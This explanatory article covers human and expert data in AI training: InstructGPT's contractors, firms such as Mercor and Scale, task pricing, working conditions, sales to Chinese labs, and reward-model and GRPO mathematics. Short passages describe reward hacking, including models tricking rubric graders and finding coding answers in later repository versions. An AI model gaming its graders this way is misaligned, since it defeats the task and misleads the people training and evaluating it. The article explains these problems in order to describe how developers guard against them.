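# Human data labelling and expert data firms in AI training: what people supply and how long they will be needed

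## What do people contribute to the training of a model?

Large language models, the programs behind ChatGPT and similar assistants, take most of their knowledge from text that people wrote for other purposes. AI developers pay people to create a smaller share of the training material by writing example answers, judging which of two answers is better, drawing up marking schemes and designing practice tasks. Material that people make or judge to train or test a model is called human data. Synthetic data is training material that a model produces. Expert data firms, also called data foundries, recruit specialists such as lawyers and mathematicians and sell the training material they produce.

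Developers train a model in stages, and people contribute differently to each. In the first stage, pretraining, the model learns to predict large amounts of text. The later stages are called post-training, and most of the paid human work happens there.

### Text prediction

During pretraining, the model receives a stretch of text and guesses the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token a little more likely. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the answer to every guess. The people who wrote the text contributed a great deal, though they didn't write it to train a model.

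Pretraining produces a model that is knowledgeable but awkward to use. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on post-training, compares how two models responded to the opening words of a sentence about who was president of the United States in 2006. A pretrained Llama model from Meta supplied George W. Bush's name, then continued with the governor of Florida, some events of that year and a remark about the Gregorian calendar. Tülu 3, which had been through post-training, treated the same words as a question and answered in two sentences, with Bush's name and the dates of his terms.

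### Demonstrations

The simplest remedy is to train the model to imitate demonstrations, which are worked answers or worked sequences of actions. The learning rule is the same as in pretraining, but the data is different. Developers usually count errors only on the answer, not on the prompt (the user's request), so that the model practises writing replies rather than requests.

InstructGPT is the best-documented early case. OpenAI built it from its text predictor GPT-3 and reused the methods for ChatGPT later in 2022. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) describe hiring about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelance marketplace, and Scale AI, a labelling company. In a screening test, candidates flagged sensitive passages, ranked answers and wrote replies to delicate prompts. The researchers looked for roughly 75% agreement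 with their own labels and a score of 6 out of 7 for the written replies. Nineteen of the contractors later filled in a survey. The largest groups were Filipinos and Bangladeshis, at 22% each, followed by Americans at 17%. About three quarters were under 35, more than a third had a master's degree, and none had a doctorate.

These contractors supplied demonstrations for some 13,000 prompts. They also wrote most of the prompts, because customers of the original GPT-3 rarely typed plain instructions and OpenAI needed some to start with. The work was small in scale by later standards. For the prompts that contractors wrote, half of the demonstrations were 18 tokens or fewer, about the length of a short sentence.

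*LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment* proposed what became known as the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in pretraining. Later training only teaches it how to present its answers, so a fairly small set of examples should be enough. If that were right, buying human data in bulk would be a waste of money. Lambert grants that a few thousand examples can change a model's style a great deal and raise its scores on some chat benchmarks. He objects that these gains do not always carry over to harder skills, and that further training on mathematics problems can improve a pretrained model's results on a range of reasoning tests. He likens the pretrained model to a racing car's chassis, which sets most of what the team can achieve in a season, but he expects this to hold mainly where post-training is light, which is no longer the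 case at the leading developers.

### Preference comparisons and the reward model

Developers collect preference comparisons, which are judgements of which of two or more answers is better, because recognising a good answer takes less time than writing one. It is also much easier to say which of two poems is better than to decide whether one deserves a 6 or a 7. Unlike a demonstration, a comparison also includes an example of what to avoid. The method predates chatbots. In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of a program's behaviour and picked the better one, called them equal, or declined to compare them.

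For InstructGPT, contractors ranked four to nine answers to each of about 33,000 prompts, most of which came from customers. A ranking of *K* answers contains *K*(*K* − 1)/2 pairs, so each ranking yielded 6 to 36 comparisons, or fewer if the contractor called a tie.

Even so, people cannot read every answer that a model produces in training. The comparisons instead go into a reward model, a model that developers train on preference comparisons so that it can score new answers. It takes in a prompt and an answer and puts out a single number. The link between those numbers and people's choices is a formula from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. If answer A has the score $r_A$ and answer B the score $r_B$, then

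$$P(\text{A preferred to B}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If two answers have scores of 1.2 and 0.2, the difference is 1, and the first answer should win about 73% of the time, since $1/(1 + e^{-1})$ is about 0.73. Scores of 6.2 and 5.2 give the same figure because only the difference enters the formula, and equal scores give 50%. Chess ratings are similar in that the gap in Elo points between two players gives an estimate of how often one will beat the other, and a player's rating is meaningful only in comparison with an opponent's.

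Training uses people's known choices to estimate the unknown scores. For each comparison, the training program uses the formula to calculate the probability of the choice the person made, and takes the negative logarithm of that probability as the error. If the scores are again 1.2 and 0.2, the error is 0.31 if the person chose the first answer and 1.31 if they chose the second. The program then adjusts the scores to reduce the error. The adjustment to the gap between them is proportional to the probability the formula gave to the opposite choice, which is 0.27 if the person chose the first answer, as expected, and 0.73 if they chose the second. After many thousands of comparisons, the reward model has picked up features of answers that people tend to prefer.

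*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, points out that fitting a reward model to comparisons is logistic regression on differences in score. A reward model's raw score is therefore not an absolute measure of quality. Developers have to check the model in other ways, for instance by measuring how often it correctly predicts comparisons left out of its training data.

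On that test, the InstructGPT reward models predicted a contractor's choice nearly as well as another contractor would have. Pairs of contractors who produced the training data agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, and pairs from a separate group that produced none of it agreed 77.3% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues split the contractors into five groups and left one out of training, the reward models predicted the choices of people in the training groups with 72.4% accuracy and those of people in the left-out group with 69.6%.

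The 73% agreement rate compares with 50% if contractors chose between two answers at random. Some of the disagreement must come from carelessness and some from differences in taste. The InstructGPT data can't separate the two well because, to save money, most comparisons were judged by only one contractor each.

The contractors' choices also reflected the instructions the researchers gave them. During training, the instructions put helpfulness to the user above truthfulness and harmlessness, while for the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first. The researchers also asked contractors to reward answers that admit uncertainty. InstructGPT developed a habit of hedging, even replying that nobody can accurately predict what happens when a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed. Ouyang and colleagues suspect that the instruction to reward uncertainty partly caused this habit,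 but they did not test it.

### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning (RL) can use a reward model's scores to train another model. The model being trained attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the training program makes higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Research papers often call one complete attempt at a task a rollout.

Lambert explains the idea with a thermostat that learns by trial and error to keep a room at 70°F. It can switch the heater on or off, and it earns a point only when the temperature is within two degrees of the target. At first it switches at random and the temperature swings wildly. After many rounds it settles on heating when the room is cold, because that has earned more points. The room is the environment, the simulated setting in which the learner acts. The rule for awarding points is the grader, the general term for whatever assigns the score.

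InstructGPT's training environment was simple. The model received a customer's prompt, its reply was the attempt, and the episode ended once the reward model had graded it. OpenAI used about 31,000 prompts at this step and collected no human labels for them. Training ran for 256,000 episodes, so each prompt was used about eight times, and a reward model trained on the contractors' rankings scored every reply. The method's main advantage is that a limited number of human judgements can steer a far larger number of attempts.

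The reward model only approximates what people want, so a model trained hard against it may learn to get high scores without doing what the task was meant to require. This is known as reward hacking. To guard against it, OpenAI subtracted a penalty from the score when the model drifted too far from the version that had learned from demonstrations.

Training environments have since become more complex. A model may now work inside a code repository or a copy of an office program, where it opens files, types and clicks through many steps before the result is scored. People have to build these environments and come up with tasks for them.

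The choice of grader depends on the task. A verifiable task is one whose result a program can check, such as adding up a restaurant bill or writing code that must pass a set of tests. The result of a non-verifiable task needs judgement. For example, no short program can tell whether a letter asking a landlord to repair the boiler is clear and polite. The grader must then be a person, a reward model or a model judge, which is a language model that reads the attempt and assigns the score. A model judge often works from a rubric, a list of weighted criteria that an expert has often written for that one task.

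The same profession can include both verifiable and unverifiable tasks. In law, a program can check an answer about which statute sets a filing deadline if someone has recorded the correct one, but it cannot check advice about whether a client should file at all. Even when a program does the checking, a person may have written the problem, the reference answer or the tests.

### What the contractors' work achieved

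InstructGPT is best known for showing that a much smaller model could produce answers people preferred. Contractors preferred the answers of a version with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion, even when the researchers gave GPT-3 some worked examples to guide its answers. At equal size, contractors preferred InstructGPT to plain GPT-3 85% of the time, and to GPT-3 with examples 71% of the time. On tasks where the answer should use only the information in the prompt, InstructGPT's answers contained made-up information in 21% of cases, against 41% for GPT-3. The final training runs took under 2% of the computing used to pretrain GPT-3.

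Another comparison in the same paper better explains why the human data mattered. Ouyang and colleagues also trained versions of GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two public collections of language tasks, using about a million examples from each. These models did slightly worse than one trained only on the contractors' 13,000 demonstrations. Contractors preferred the full InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of cases and to the T0 model in 79%. The researchers attribute this to public collections favouring tasks that a program can score easily, such as classification and short question answering. Those tasks made up about 18% of what OpenAI's customers asked for, while open-ended writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

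The judges were people whom OpenAI had hired and instructed, so their verdicts measure agreement with that group's idea of a good answer. The separate group of contractors reached similar verdicts, so the preference was not peculiar to the first group, but both groups came from the same two suppliers. The small model followed instructions better than the large one, but the preference for its answers doesn't show that it knew more. The researchers generally told contractors to skip items that called for expertise they lacked, so the experiment provides little evidence about work that only a specialist can judge.

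### From image tags to marking schemes

Paid labelling is older than language models, and for years it meant labelling pictures. ImageNet, a large repository of labelled images, relied on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace that opened in 2005, where anyone can offer small tasks for small payments. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) describes how workers saw a set of candidate images with a definition of an object and a link to its Wikipedia page, then ticked the images that contained the object. A check of the labels found five errors, a precision of 99.7%. A yearly contest based on ImageNet ran from 2010 to 2017. In 2012 a neural network by Krizhevsky, Sutskever and Hinton won it by a wide margin, which drew the attention of both industry and universities. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, recounts that Gray, an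 anthropologist, and Suri, a computer scientist, later coined the term "ghost work" for this kind of labour.

The next datasets required more detailed labels. For *Microsoft COCO* (2014), workers on the same marketplace labelled over 2.5 million objects, first noting which of 91 categories appeared in a picture and then marking each instance. The researchers compared the workers with experts on the category step and found that several workers together missed fewer objects than any single expert. When almost anyone can see the right answer, a developer can hire several people without special skills and pool their answers. One person's oversight then does little harm, but pooling doesn't help when none of them can answer the question.

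Language models moved the work toward such questions gradually. The InstructGPT contractors needed good English and judgement, and ChatGPT used the same methods with small changes in how OpenAI collected the data. Soon after ChatGPT's release, a set of only 10,000 human-written examples could still be the best available data for teaching a model to follow instructions. Lambert reports that large synthetic datasets now work best for most tasks. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2024 with its full recipe, was trained on about a million demonstrations, most of them generated by other models, then on about a million preference pairs, and finally with a short round of RL on some 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. DeepSeek-R1 then showed what RL on verifiable tasks could do at a much larger scale.

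Models took over much of the writing of ordinary example answers, and the paid work moved to tasks that require professional expertise. Developers now look for physicians, lawyers, engineers and mathematicians, many of whom do this alongside their main job. These experts write tasks from their own field that current models get wrong, and they specify what a good result must contain. Several of the training recipes that developers published up to 2026 suggest one reason for the demand. In these recipes, developers train separate specialist models, each with its own demonstrations and extensive reinforcement learning, and then merge the specialists' skills into one model. Kimi K3 drew on nine such specialists, and DeepSeek V4 and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra each drew on more than ten. Each specialist needs tasks from its own domain and a grader that can tell good work from bad, whether people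 or other models supply them.

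## What do expert data firms sell, how is it made and what does it cost?

Expert data firms sell a range of products to laboratories that want a model to do office work, from single worked answers to a simulated office with software, files and assignments. Many orders combine several of these.

### What the firms sell

Expert data firms still sell demonstrations, though a single one can now take an expert hours to produce. Josh Dzieza's *You Could Be Next* (2026), a report for The Verge and *New York* magazine, draws on interviews with more than 30 workers. One of them, whom he calls Katya, wrote questions that a chatbot user might ask, an ideal answer to each, and a detailed list of what made the answer ideal. Other workers also explained every step that led to the answer, in the voice of a chatbot thinking aloud, so that a model could learn the reasoning as well as the result.

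Comparisons and ratings take less writing. On her next project, Katya rated conversations between a chatbot and people in Malaysia and Vietnam who seemed to be practising their English. She marked how well the chatbot followed instructions and whether its tone was right. AI companies hire journalists to judge whether a text is clear, accurate and well structured, according to the Reuters Institute's *Meet the journalists training the AI models that might replace them*. ChinaTalk, a newsletter on China and technology, explains that a firm may hire management consultants and designers to grade sample slide decks.

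A rubric breaks such a judgement into criteria with points attached. El Cronista's *La última jugada del megamillonario más “escuchado” por Milei* describes the work of Tasha Kozak, a school social worker in Florida. Her team at Mercor, one of the largest expert data firms, asks a model to write the developmental history of a pupil who needs an individual education plan. The fictional case file contains notes from interviews with parent and child, school records and a medical report. A rubric for this history might give five points for reporting the diagnosis correctly and three for noting where parent and child disagree, and deduct points for any invented detail.

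Firms usually sell a rubric as part of a task, which is a prompt and a grader. Barber and Denain, who interviewed 18 people in the trade for the research institute Epoch AI in January 2026, give an example from finance. The model works in a copy of the Bloomberg terminal, a data service for traders, and must find the five-year growth rate of each company on a list, and a program then checks the figures.

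The copy of the terminal is an environment. Other environments imitate Airbnb or Excel, and one copy of Excel can support hundreds of tasks, such as building a table of revenue by region from raw sales data. Brendan Foody, Mercor's chief executive, describes a more elaborate environment in Sequoia Capital's *How RL Environments Are Built, and Why They're Your AI Moat*, a talk from the summer of 2026. Lawyers from firms such as Latham & Watkins wrote a scenario based on a project they had worked on and outlined all the emails and files the project would have produced. Mercor then loaded these into copies of Google's office programs. In one task, the model has to search the files and work out how an oil tanker company's maximum liability compares with another company's.

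Any of these tasks can also serve as a test if the developer keeps it out of training. An employee of one environment start-up told Barber and Denain that requests for training environments outnumber requests for tests by ten or twenty to one. GDPval, a test set from OpenAI, covers 44 occupations. Its tasks include filing a tax return for a fictitious person and preparing slides as an adviser to a resort. *RL Environments and RL for Science* (Kourabi and Patel, 2026) reports that OpenAI created the set with professionals who averaged 14 years of experience.

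Firms also buy records of work that people did for other reasons. A code repository, which stores a program's files and every change made to them, contains bugs and engineers' fixes for them. A developer can restore the code to its state before a fix, ask the model to repair it, and run the engineers' tests on the result. Most changes in public repositories are unsuitable. Kourabi and Patel describe an automated pipeline that started with 450,000 proposed changes and ended with 21,336 usable tasks, under 5% of the total. This makes private repositories valuable, and ChinaTalk reports that data firms spend huge sums on them. Kourabi and Patel believe that buyers are acquiring defunct start-ups for their code.

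Companies outside software are often unwilling to share records that would help a model automate their business. TechCrunch's *How AI labs use Mercor to get the data companies won't share* describes how labs instead use Mercor to hire former employees of those companies, who reconstruct the work by filling in forms and writing reports. The lawyers who built Mercor's legal environment similarly drew on their own past projects.

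Voice models have created demand for recordings. Dzieza met an aspiring screenwriter whose job was to ask a chatbot for a fitness plan while rattling pots and pans in the kitchen. Ernest, a former online tutor, listened to one-minute conversations at a tenth of normal speed and marked to the millisecond when each speaker started and stopped.

Robots need demonstrations of movement, and few usable ones exist online. An operator typically steers a robot arm by remote control while cameras film it and sensors record the position of each joint. The robot's model learns to predict the next movement from the camera images, much as a language model learns to predict the next word. Recording an hour of this data requires a robot and at least an hour of someone's time. Some companies therefore film people doing chores with a camera on the head or wrist. This is cheaper, but the film doesn't record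 the joint positions that a robot would have to reproduce.

### One slide deck, from order to delivery

Practice differs between firms, but an order might begin when a laboratory finds that its model makes poor presentations and asks for several hundred slide-deck tasks from management consulting. Foody says that Mercor starts with the improvement a customer wants, then works out how many tasks that requires and the price of each.

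The firm then looks for consultants. Applicants to Mercor have a video interview of about 20 minutes with an AI agent, which reviews their CV and asks follow-up questions. They can retake it up to three times, and some roles also require written exercises, according to Contrary Research, which publishes company profiles. When Kozak described a family she had helped, the agent asked her to say more about the parent, much as her human supervisors would have done. Mercor claims to accept only 1% to 2% of applicants, according to the Turkish news site Bianet. Rejected applicants on Reddit, some with doctorates, say they see no pattern in who gets in.

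The recruits first create the fictional business in which the task takes place. Mercor tells them in its training material to role-play a real team from their profession, and each team gets its own email accounts, calendar and chat app. In one of Dzieza's examples, a mining company is considering entering the data-centre business, and the team has to produce a hundred or more files about this, including meeting notes and financial forecasts. One worker recalled spending 16 hours a day on such files for several days. The workers did not know how many teams there were, but one was called Management Consulting World No. 133.

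It isn't clear how much of this material people write by hand. Dzieza found that all the data firms strictly forbade their workers to use AI, because the firms sell human expertise. A few months later, Foody said that experts should certainly use models to fill out the documents. He said people matter most for writing the task and its grader, and that it also helps if they outline the files.

A second team takes the finished files and writes the task. The task might be to make a ten-slide deck advising the board whether to build the data centre. Laboratories often want only tasks that current models fail, which workers call stumpers. These are hard to write because it is difficult to predict where models will fail. A model may solve an advanced physics problem and then plan a train journey with a change between two lines that never meet. The writer also makes a reference deck and a rubric.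 For the mining company, one criterion might be that the deck gives the construction cost from the forecast, and another that it mentions a power supply problem described only in the meeting notes.

Next, another consultant does a blind solve by making the deck from the prompt and the files without seeing the reference deck. If the model fails every time but the consultant succeeds, the task is hard but possible. If the consultant fails too, a file may be missing, or the rubric may require a figure that nobody could work out. Other workers review the rubric.

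The firm then has the model attempt the task many times. RL works by comparing attempts at the same task, so the model learns nothing from a task if every attempt gets the same score. Several of Barber and Denain's interviewees wanted a success rate of at least 2% or 3%, or at least one success in 64 or 128 attempts. A handful of attempts is too few to check this. If the true rate is 2%, ten attempts will all fail about 82% of the time, compared with about 8% for 128 attempts. A laboratory may still include some tasks that the model never solves, because the model may become able to solve them later in training. The laboratory might drop a task once the model succeeds in about 70% of attempts.

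These trial runs also test the grader. Mercor has the model make ten attempts and scores them with the rubric. People and software then check whether the scores fit the aim of the task. If the rubric gave points for a cost chart and one deck earned them with an empty chart, the writer would add that the chart's values must match the forecast, and the firm would run the attempts again. In coding tasks, models have found the answer by looking at later versions of the repository. One founder told Barber and Denain that it takes a great many rounds to keep models from tricking a grader in such ways.

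Finally, the laboratory receives the environment and its tasks, often as a container, a software package that runs the same way on any machine. The laboratory can use the tasks for RL or as tests, or save a model's successful attempts as demonstrations for another model to imitate. One founder said that laboratories behind the leaders tend to be more interested in the demonstrations because large-scale RL is difficult to set up.

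None of these steps is especially difficult for a single deck, but the founders Barber and Denain interviewed had trouble repeating them for thousands of decks at the same standard. One said that experts are fairly easy to find, but managing them and checking their work is the hard part.

### What it costs

Barber and Denain's interviewees agreed on a broad range of prices, and Foody later gave a wider one for Mercor.

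| Product | Price | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Most tasks | $200 to $2,000 each | Barber and Denain |
| Unusually complex software task | about $20,000 (rare) | Barber and Denain |
| Tasks from Mercor, mid-2026 | $50 to $10,000 each | Sequoia Capital |
| Copy of a website | about $20,000 | Kourabi and Patel |
| Close copy of a complex product such as Slack | about $300,000 | Barber and Denain |
| Exclusive rights | four to five times the non-exclusive price | Barber and Denain |

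Much of the price of a task is wages. Foody gives the example of a task that takes an expert ten hours at $150 an hour, which costs the firm $1,500 before it adds a margin. He mentions $2,000 as a price for legal tasks. If the firm sold the example task at that price, it would keep $500, or a quarter, for management, checking and profit. He says that some laboratories buy 50,000 tasks a month. At $2,000 each, one such laboratory would pay $100 million a month, well over half of Mercor's revenue at the time. Either tasks bought in such bulk must usually be much cheaper, or orders of that size must be rare.

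Laboratories also pay for the computing that each task uses in training. Mechanize, a start-up that builds coding environments, puts this at about $2,400 per task. Barber and Denain conclude that a cheap but faulty task may waste more money than it saves. The argument is weaker for small training runs. Mercor reports an experiment in which GLM 4.7, an open Chinese model, was trained on 1,800 of Mercor's tasks. By Mercor's own figures, the model's score on corporate law rose from 4.7% to 26.6%. The computing cost about $500,000, or roughly $280 per task. At $2,000 per task, the data for such a run would cost about seven times as much as the computing.

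A firm that can find six buyers for a set of tasks earns more by selling to all of them than by selling to one at the premium for exclusive rights. It also has reason to sell quickly, because the set loses value as models improve. ChinaTalk points out that a developer could eventually have a leading model make the example slides or even the slide-making environment. Foody says that Mercor has spent hundreds of millions of dollars of its own money on off-the-shelf sets, which it sells to several customers. Newer laboratories buy many of these sets, since it would make little sense for ten companies to pay separately for the same work.

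### Pay and working conditions

Pay depends heavily on the field. *Feeding the machine*, an article on the data industry, reports that workers on Surge AI's platform DataAnnotation earned around $30 an hour. The advertisement that led Katya to Mercor offered copywriters $45 or more. Conversations with Tyler's *Brendan Foody on Teaching AI and the Future of Knowledge Work* mentions that Mercor pays poets $150, and TechCrunch reports up to $200 for people with experience in a particular industry. The highest rate in the press is $1,000 an hour, from the headline of Advisor Perspectives' *Some AI Gig Workers Make $1,000 an Hour. Can That Last?* (2026).

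Expert data work is a part-time job for most people. Mercor counted 2.5 million hours of expert work in the second quarter of 2026. Dzieza estimates that about 30,000 people work there each week, which would mean an average of about six hours a week each. The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026) reports that Mercor pays its 30,000 contractors more than $4 million a day, or about $130 per person. These averages cover very different situations. Kozak works in the evenings after her job at the school and earns as much in 20 hours a week as she does in 40 hours of social work. Chris told Dzieza that Mercor was his only income. He had lost his job writing for a television programme and later learned that the producers were using ChatGPT to draft episodes.

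Hourly rates overstate what people earn, because they are not paid while they wait for work. Katya's first project stopped after two days, and a supervisor announced a few days later that it had been cancelled. On another project, managers would post that tasks were coming in half an hour, and hundreds of people would rush to claim them before they ran out. A communications specialist whom Bianet calls Victoria went from 20 paid hours a week to a total of three in her last two weeks, after the project tripled its workforce. Deniz, a consultant for the Russian company Yandex, had two years of steady work before his team of 30 learned by email that the project was over.

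Conditions often get worse during a project. Nearly all the workers Dzieza interviewed at Mercor described growing demands, shorter time limits and falling pay. When Katya joined a project much like her first, she earned $8 an hour less and also had to find questions that the model got wrong. AI Productivity, a technology site, describes a Mercor project with about 5,000 workers that ended and was replaced by one that paid less. Mercor justified the cut by promising steadier work and a higher limit on weekly hours.

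At Mercor, a program called Insightful records working time to the second and monitors what people do on their computers. The company may deduct time that the software classes as unproductive, and if someone doesn't type for a few minutes, the program shows a message asking whether they are still working. Chris was so afraid of exceeding the time limits that he switched the timer off and read instructions unpaid. Data firms say they need the software to record hours accurately and to stop people from using AI. But the pressure can also lead people to use AI. A retail specialist whose time per task fell from eight hours to three and a half turned off Insightful and asked chatbots to help her write the tasks.

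These accounts come from people who agreed to talk to reporters, often under false names, so we can't tell from them how common each problem is. Bianet notes that some workers benefit from the flexibility. But workers at several companies make the same complaints about waiting, time limits and sudden cancellation.

Confidentiality rules keep workers from knowing or saying much about their work. Managers call the laboratory only "the client", and every project has a code name. Workers who discuss a project online sometimes give its code name another code name, so that a project called Raven becomes Poe. One Mercor agreement allows people to say only that they provide expertise in their field to help a leading AI laboratory improve its models. Workers therefore have little to show when they try to use the work to get a better job.

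On 30 March 2026 a group called Lapsus$ claimed to have stolen four terabytes of data from Mercor, including workers' video interviews and personal details, according to Kannegieter's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. The group reportedly asked $1 million for a copy, less than Mercor was then paying its contractors a day. Within days, Meta suspended its contracts with Mercor, reportedly because it feared that the breach had exposed its development methods. Contractors brought several class actions against Mercor in April.

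Other lawsuits concern whether the workers are employees. Data firms treat most of them as independent contractors, who in the United States generally have no right to a minimum wage or overtime pay. The workers argue that a company that sets their time limits and watches their screens is their employer. In April 2026 Scale AI agreed to pay $12.5 million to settle claims over misclassification, unpaid waiting time, monitoring and psychological harm from disturbing material. Surge faces similar claims about pay and status. A settlement leaves the legal question open, so it is unclear how much of their cheap, flexible labour data firms would keep if a court ruled against them.

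### The suppliers and the laboratories' own teams

The large suppliers started from different businesses. Scale AI built its business on mass labelling by a large, low-paid workforce, and for years was one of the laboratories' main contractors. It lost that position in 2025, after Meta bought a large stake and rival laboratories worried that Meta would learn what data they were ordering. Buteau, in *The Human Data Supply Chain Behind Frontier AI*, concludes that neutrality has become part of what a data firm sells. Scale has since moved into environments, and says it has more than 700,000 people with degrees registered to work for it.

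Surge AI competed with Scale by recruiting more selectively, checking work more closely and paying more. Its founder, Edwin Chen, ran it for years without outside investors. Contrary Research's *Surge AI* says that the firm works in over 70 languages and that its experts include doctors, lawyers and winners of the Fields Medal, the highest honour in mathematics.

Three 19-year-olds founded Mercor in 2023 as a recruitment platform that matched software engineers abroad with American companies. So many AI developers asked it for experts to make training data that supplying them became its main business. Handshake also began in recruitment and draws on its job network for students and graduates. Turing began with software engineers and still specialises in technical work. Snorkel AI first sold software that labels data using rules written by experts, and later added datasets made by experts.

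Kourabi and Patel counted more than 35 young companies that specialise in environments. Most have fewer than 20 employees and at most three customers. These companies need engineers as much as subject experts, and some have offered salaries of half a million dollars, according to Greenbot's *Silicon Valley turns to virtual environments to teach AI*. Large firms have the advantage when a laboratory needs several hundred accountants at short notice, because a small company can't supply them.

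Laboratories make some of this material themselves, which saves them the supplier's margin and keeps their plans confidential. For tasks in AI research, their own staff are the experts. OpenAI is building an in-house team and runs a private platform for contractors called Feather, while xAI has employed its own "AI tutors" from the start. Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic buys from more than a dozen environment companies, often as their first customer, and wants enough competition among them to bring prices down. Google owns Docs and Sheets, so it doesn't need to buy copies of them. Other laboratories work with software companies, as Anthropic does with Benchling, which makes software for biologists.

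### Sales to Chinese laboratories

American data firms also sell to Chinese laboratories, and their sales include off-the-shelf datasets. Forbes BiH's *Isti dobavljači rade za OpenAI i Kinu*, a summary of an August 2026 *Forbes* investigation, lists Surge, Mercor, AfterQuery and Turing among the sellers and Tencent, Alibaba, Ant Group and ByteDance among the customers. ChinaTalk found at least nine American sellers. Its evidence includes data showing that Mercor sold software engineering environments to Alibaba.

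*Forbes* estimates that the six largest Chinese laboratories spend about $500 million a year with American data firms. The newsletter Roko's Basilisk reports that this rough figure came from two entrepreneurs in the business, who relied on estimates by executives at Tencent and ByteDance. AfterQuery earns at least $50 million a year from Chinese customers, about half its revenue. Mercor earned about 2% of its second-quarter revenue from them, which can't have been much more than $10 million for the quarter. Together the two firms would account for less than a fifth of the estimate, so either Surge and the others sell much more or the estimate is too high.

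An environment that an American laboratory has already used is less likely to be broken, so a Chinese laboratory that buys it wastes less computing on discovering faults. ChinaTalk reports that Chinese laboratories have bought exactly the same products as Anthropic and OpenAI for this reason. Exclusive contracts only partly protect American laboratories, because a data firm that has built one copy of PowerPoint knows which mistakes to avoid in the next. Kourabi and Patel believe that purchased environments contributed greatly to two Chinese models of 2025, Kimi K2 Thinking and GLM-4.6, but they give no measurement that separates this from other causes. Chinese laboratories can also train on answers from American models, which costs far less than buying environments.

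The United States restricts exports of advanced chips to China but has no comparable barrier to sales of AI training data. Townhall's *New Report Scrutinizes US AI Data Sales to China* (2026) reports that Consumer Action for a Strong Economy, an advocacy group, has called for targeted restrictions. The group objects especially to Surge, which has worked for the US Air Force and Army and reportedly supplies Tencent. The Pentagon lists Tencent as a Chinese military company, which Tencent disputes. Michael McCaul, a Republican congressman, has warned data firms to stop working for China if they want government contracts. Global Times' *Forcing businesses to cut ties with China shows US anxiety*, a commentary in a Chinese state newspaper, argues that cost and quality drive the trade and that a ban would make China more determined to supply itself. According to Kourabi and Patel, Chinese investors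 are already trying to set up cheaper domestic data firms. A ban would give those firms more customers, though they would have to find and manage the experts themselves.

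## Why does reinforcement learning need people when a program cannot check the answer?

A large reinforcement learning run makes millions of attempts, and each one needs a score. When a program cannot check the results, as with slide decks, no developer could afford to have experts score every attempt. Developers instead pay experts to build a reusable grader that applies their judgement. This is far cheaper, but it works only if the grader is very accurate, and training tends to make the grader less reliable.

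### How scores become learning

A score means little on its own. Six points out of ten is a good result on a task where the model usually gets two, and a poor one where it usually gets nine. The RL method behind InstructGPT deals with this by training a second model, typically about as large as the first, to estimate what score to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts the same task several times, with different results because it picks its words partly at random, and the group's average serves as the expected score. Each attempt then gets an advantage:

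$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Here $r_i$ is the score of attempt $i$, $G$ is the number of attempts in the group, and std is the standard deviation, which measures how widely the scores are spread.

Suppose a model drafts the same contract clause four times, and the grader gives one draft a 1 and the other three a 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each draft's advantage is its score minus the mean, divided by the standard deviation, which is about 1.73 for the good draft and about −0.58 for each of the others. The training program makes the words of the good draft more likely and those of the bad drafts less likely, in proportion to their advantages, with a limit to prevent sudden large changes. Every word in a draft gets the same advantage, so a pointless sentence in the good draft becomes more likely too. Such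 accidents should largely cancel out over many tasks.

If all four drafts score 0, or all four score 1, each score equals the mean and every advantage is zero. The model then learns nothing from the task, although the developer has paid for four attempts.

### Tasks that are neither too easy nor impossible

A task is useful only if the model sometimes succeeds at it and sometimes fails. If the model succeeds on each attempt with probability $p$, a group of $N$ attempts contains at least one success and one failure with probability $1 - p^N - (1-p)^N$.

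| Success rate | Mixed group with 4 attempts | With 16 attempts | With 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% or 98% | 8% | 28% | 73% |
| 10% or 90% | 34% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |

A developer can keep sampling until a group contains both successes and failures, but this takes many attempts when the model almost always fails or almost always succeeds. *Single-stream Policy Optimization* (2025) gives the average number of attempts as $1/(p(1-p)) - 1$, where $p$ is the success rate. This is 3 at a success rate of 50% and about 50 at 2%.

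Mixed groups also differ in how much a model can learn from them. *Rollout Pass-Rate Control* (2026) counts the pairs that contain one success and one failure. Sixteen attempts contain 64 such pairs if eight succeed, but only 15 if one succeeds. *Learning on the Job* (2025) points out that the average size of the advantages in GRPO also peaks at a success rate of 50%. In the contract clause example, this average was 0.87, and it would have been 1 if two of the four drafts had been good.

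Dividing by the standard deviation complicates this because, as Lambert notes, it produces larger advantages on questions that the model gets nearly always right or nearly always wrong. A single success among 64 attempts has an advantage of about 7.9. That helps when the model has found a rare solution, but a bad attempt that the grader passes by mistake gets the same boost. If the model succeeds in 2% of its attempts and the grader also passes 2% of the failures, about half of the passes are wrong. With the same grader and a success rate of 50%, only about 2% of the passes would be wrong. The hard tasks that laboratories ask experts to write therefore need much more accurate graders than easy ones do.

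In practice, developers accept a wide range of success rates, from 2% or 3% up to about 70% among the people Barber and Denain interviewed. One of them suggested mixing tasks that the model never solves with some that it solves 5% of the time and some that it solves 30% of the time. *ReNCE* (2026), which proposes an alternative to GRPO, trains only on tasks that the model currently solves in at most half of its attempts, and permanently removes any task that the model solves more than 80% of the time. These ranges favour difficult tasks, which makes sense because tasks become easier as the model improves. A task that starts at 5% may pass through the most useful range during training, whereas one that starts at 70% is already nearly too easy to be useful.

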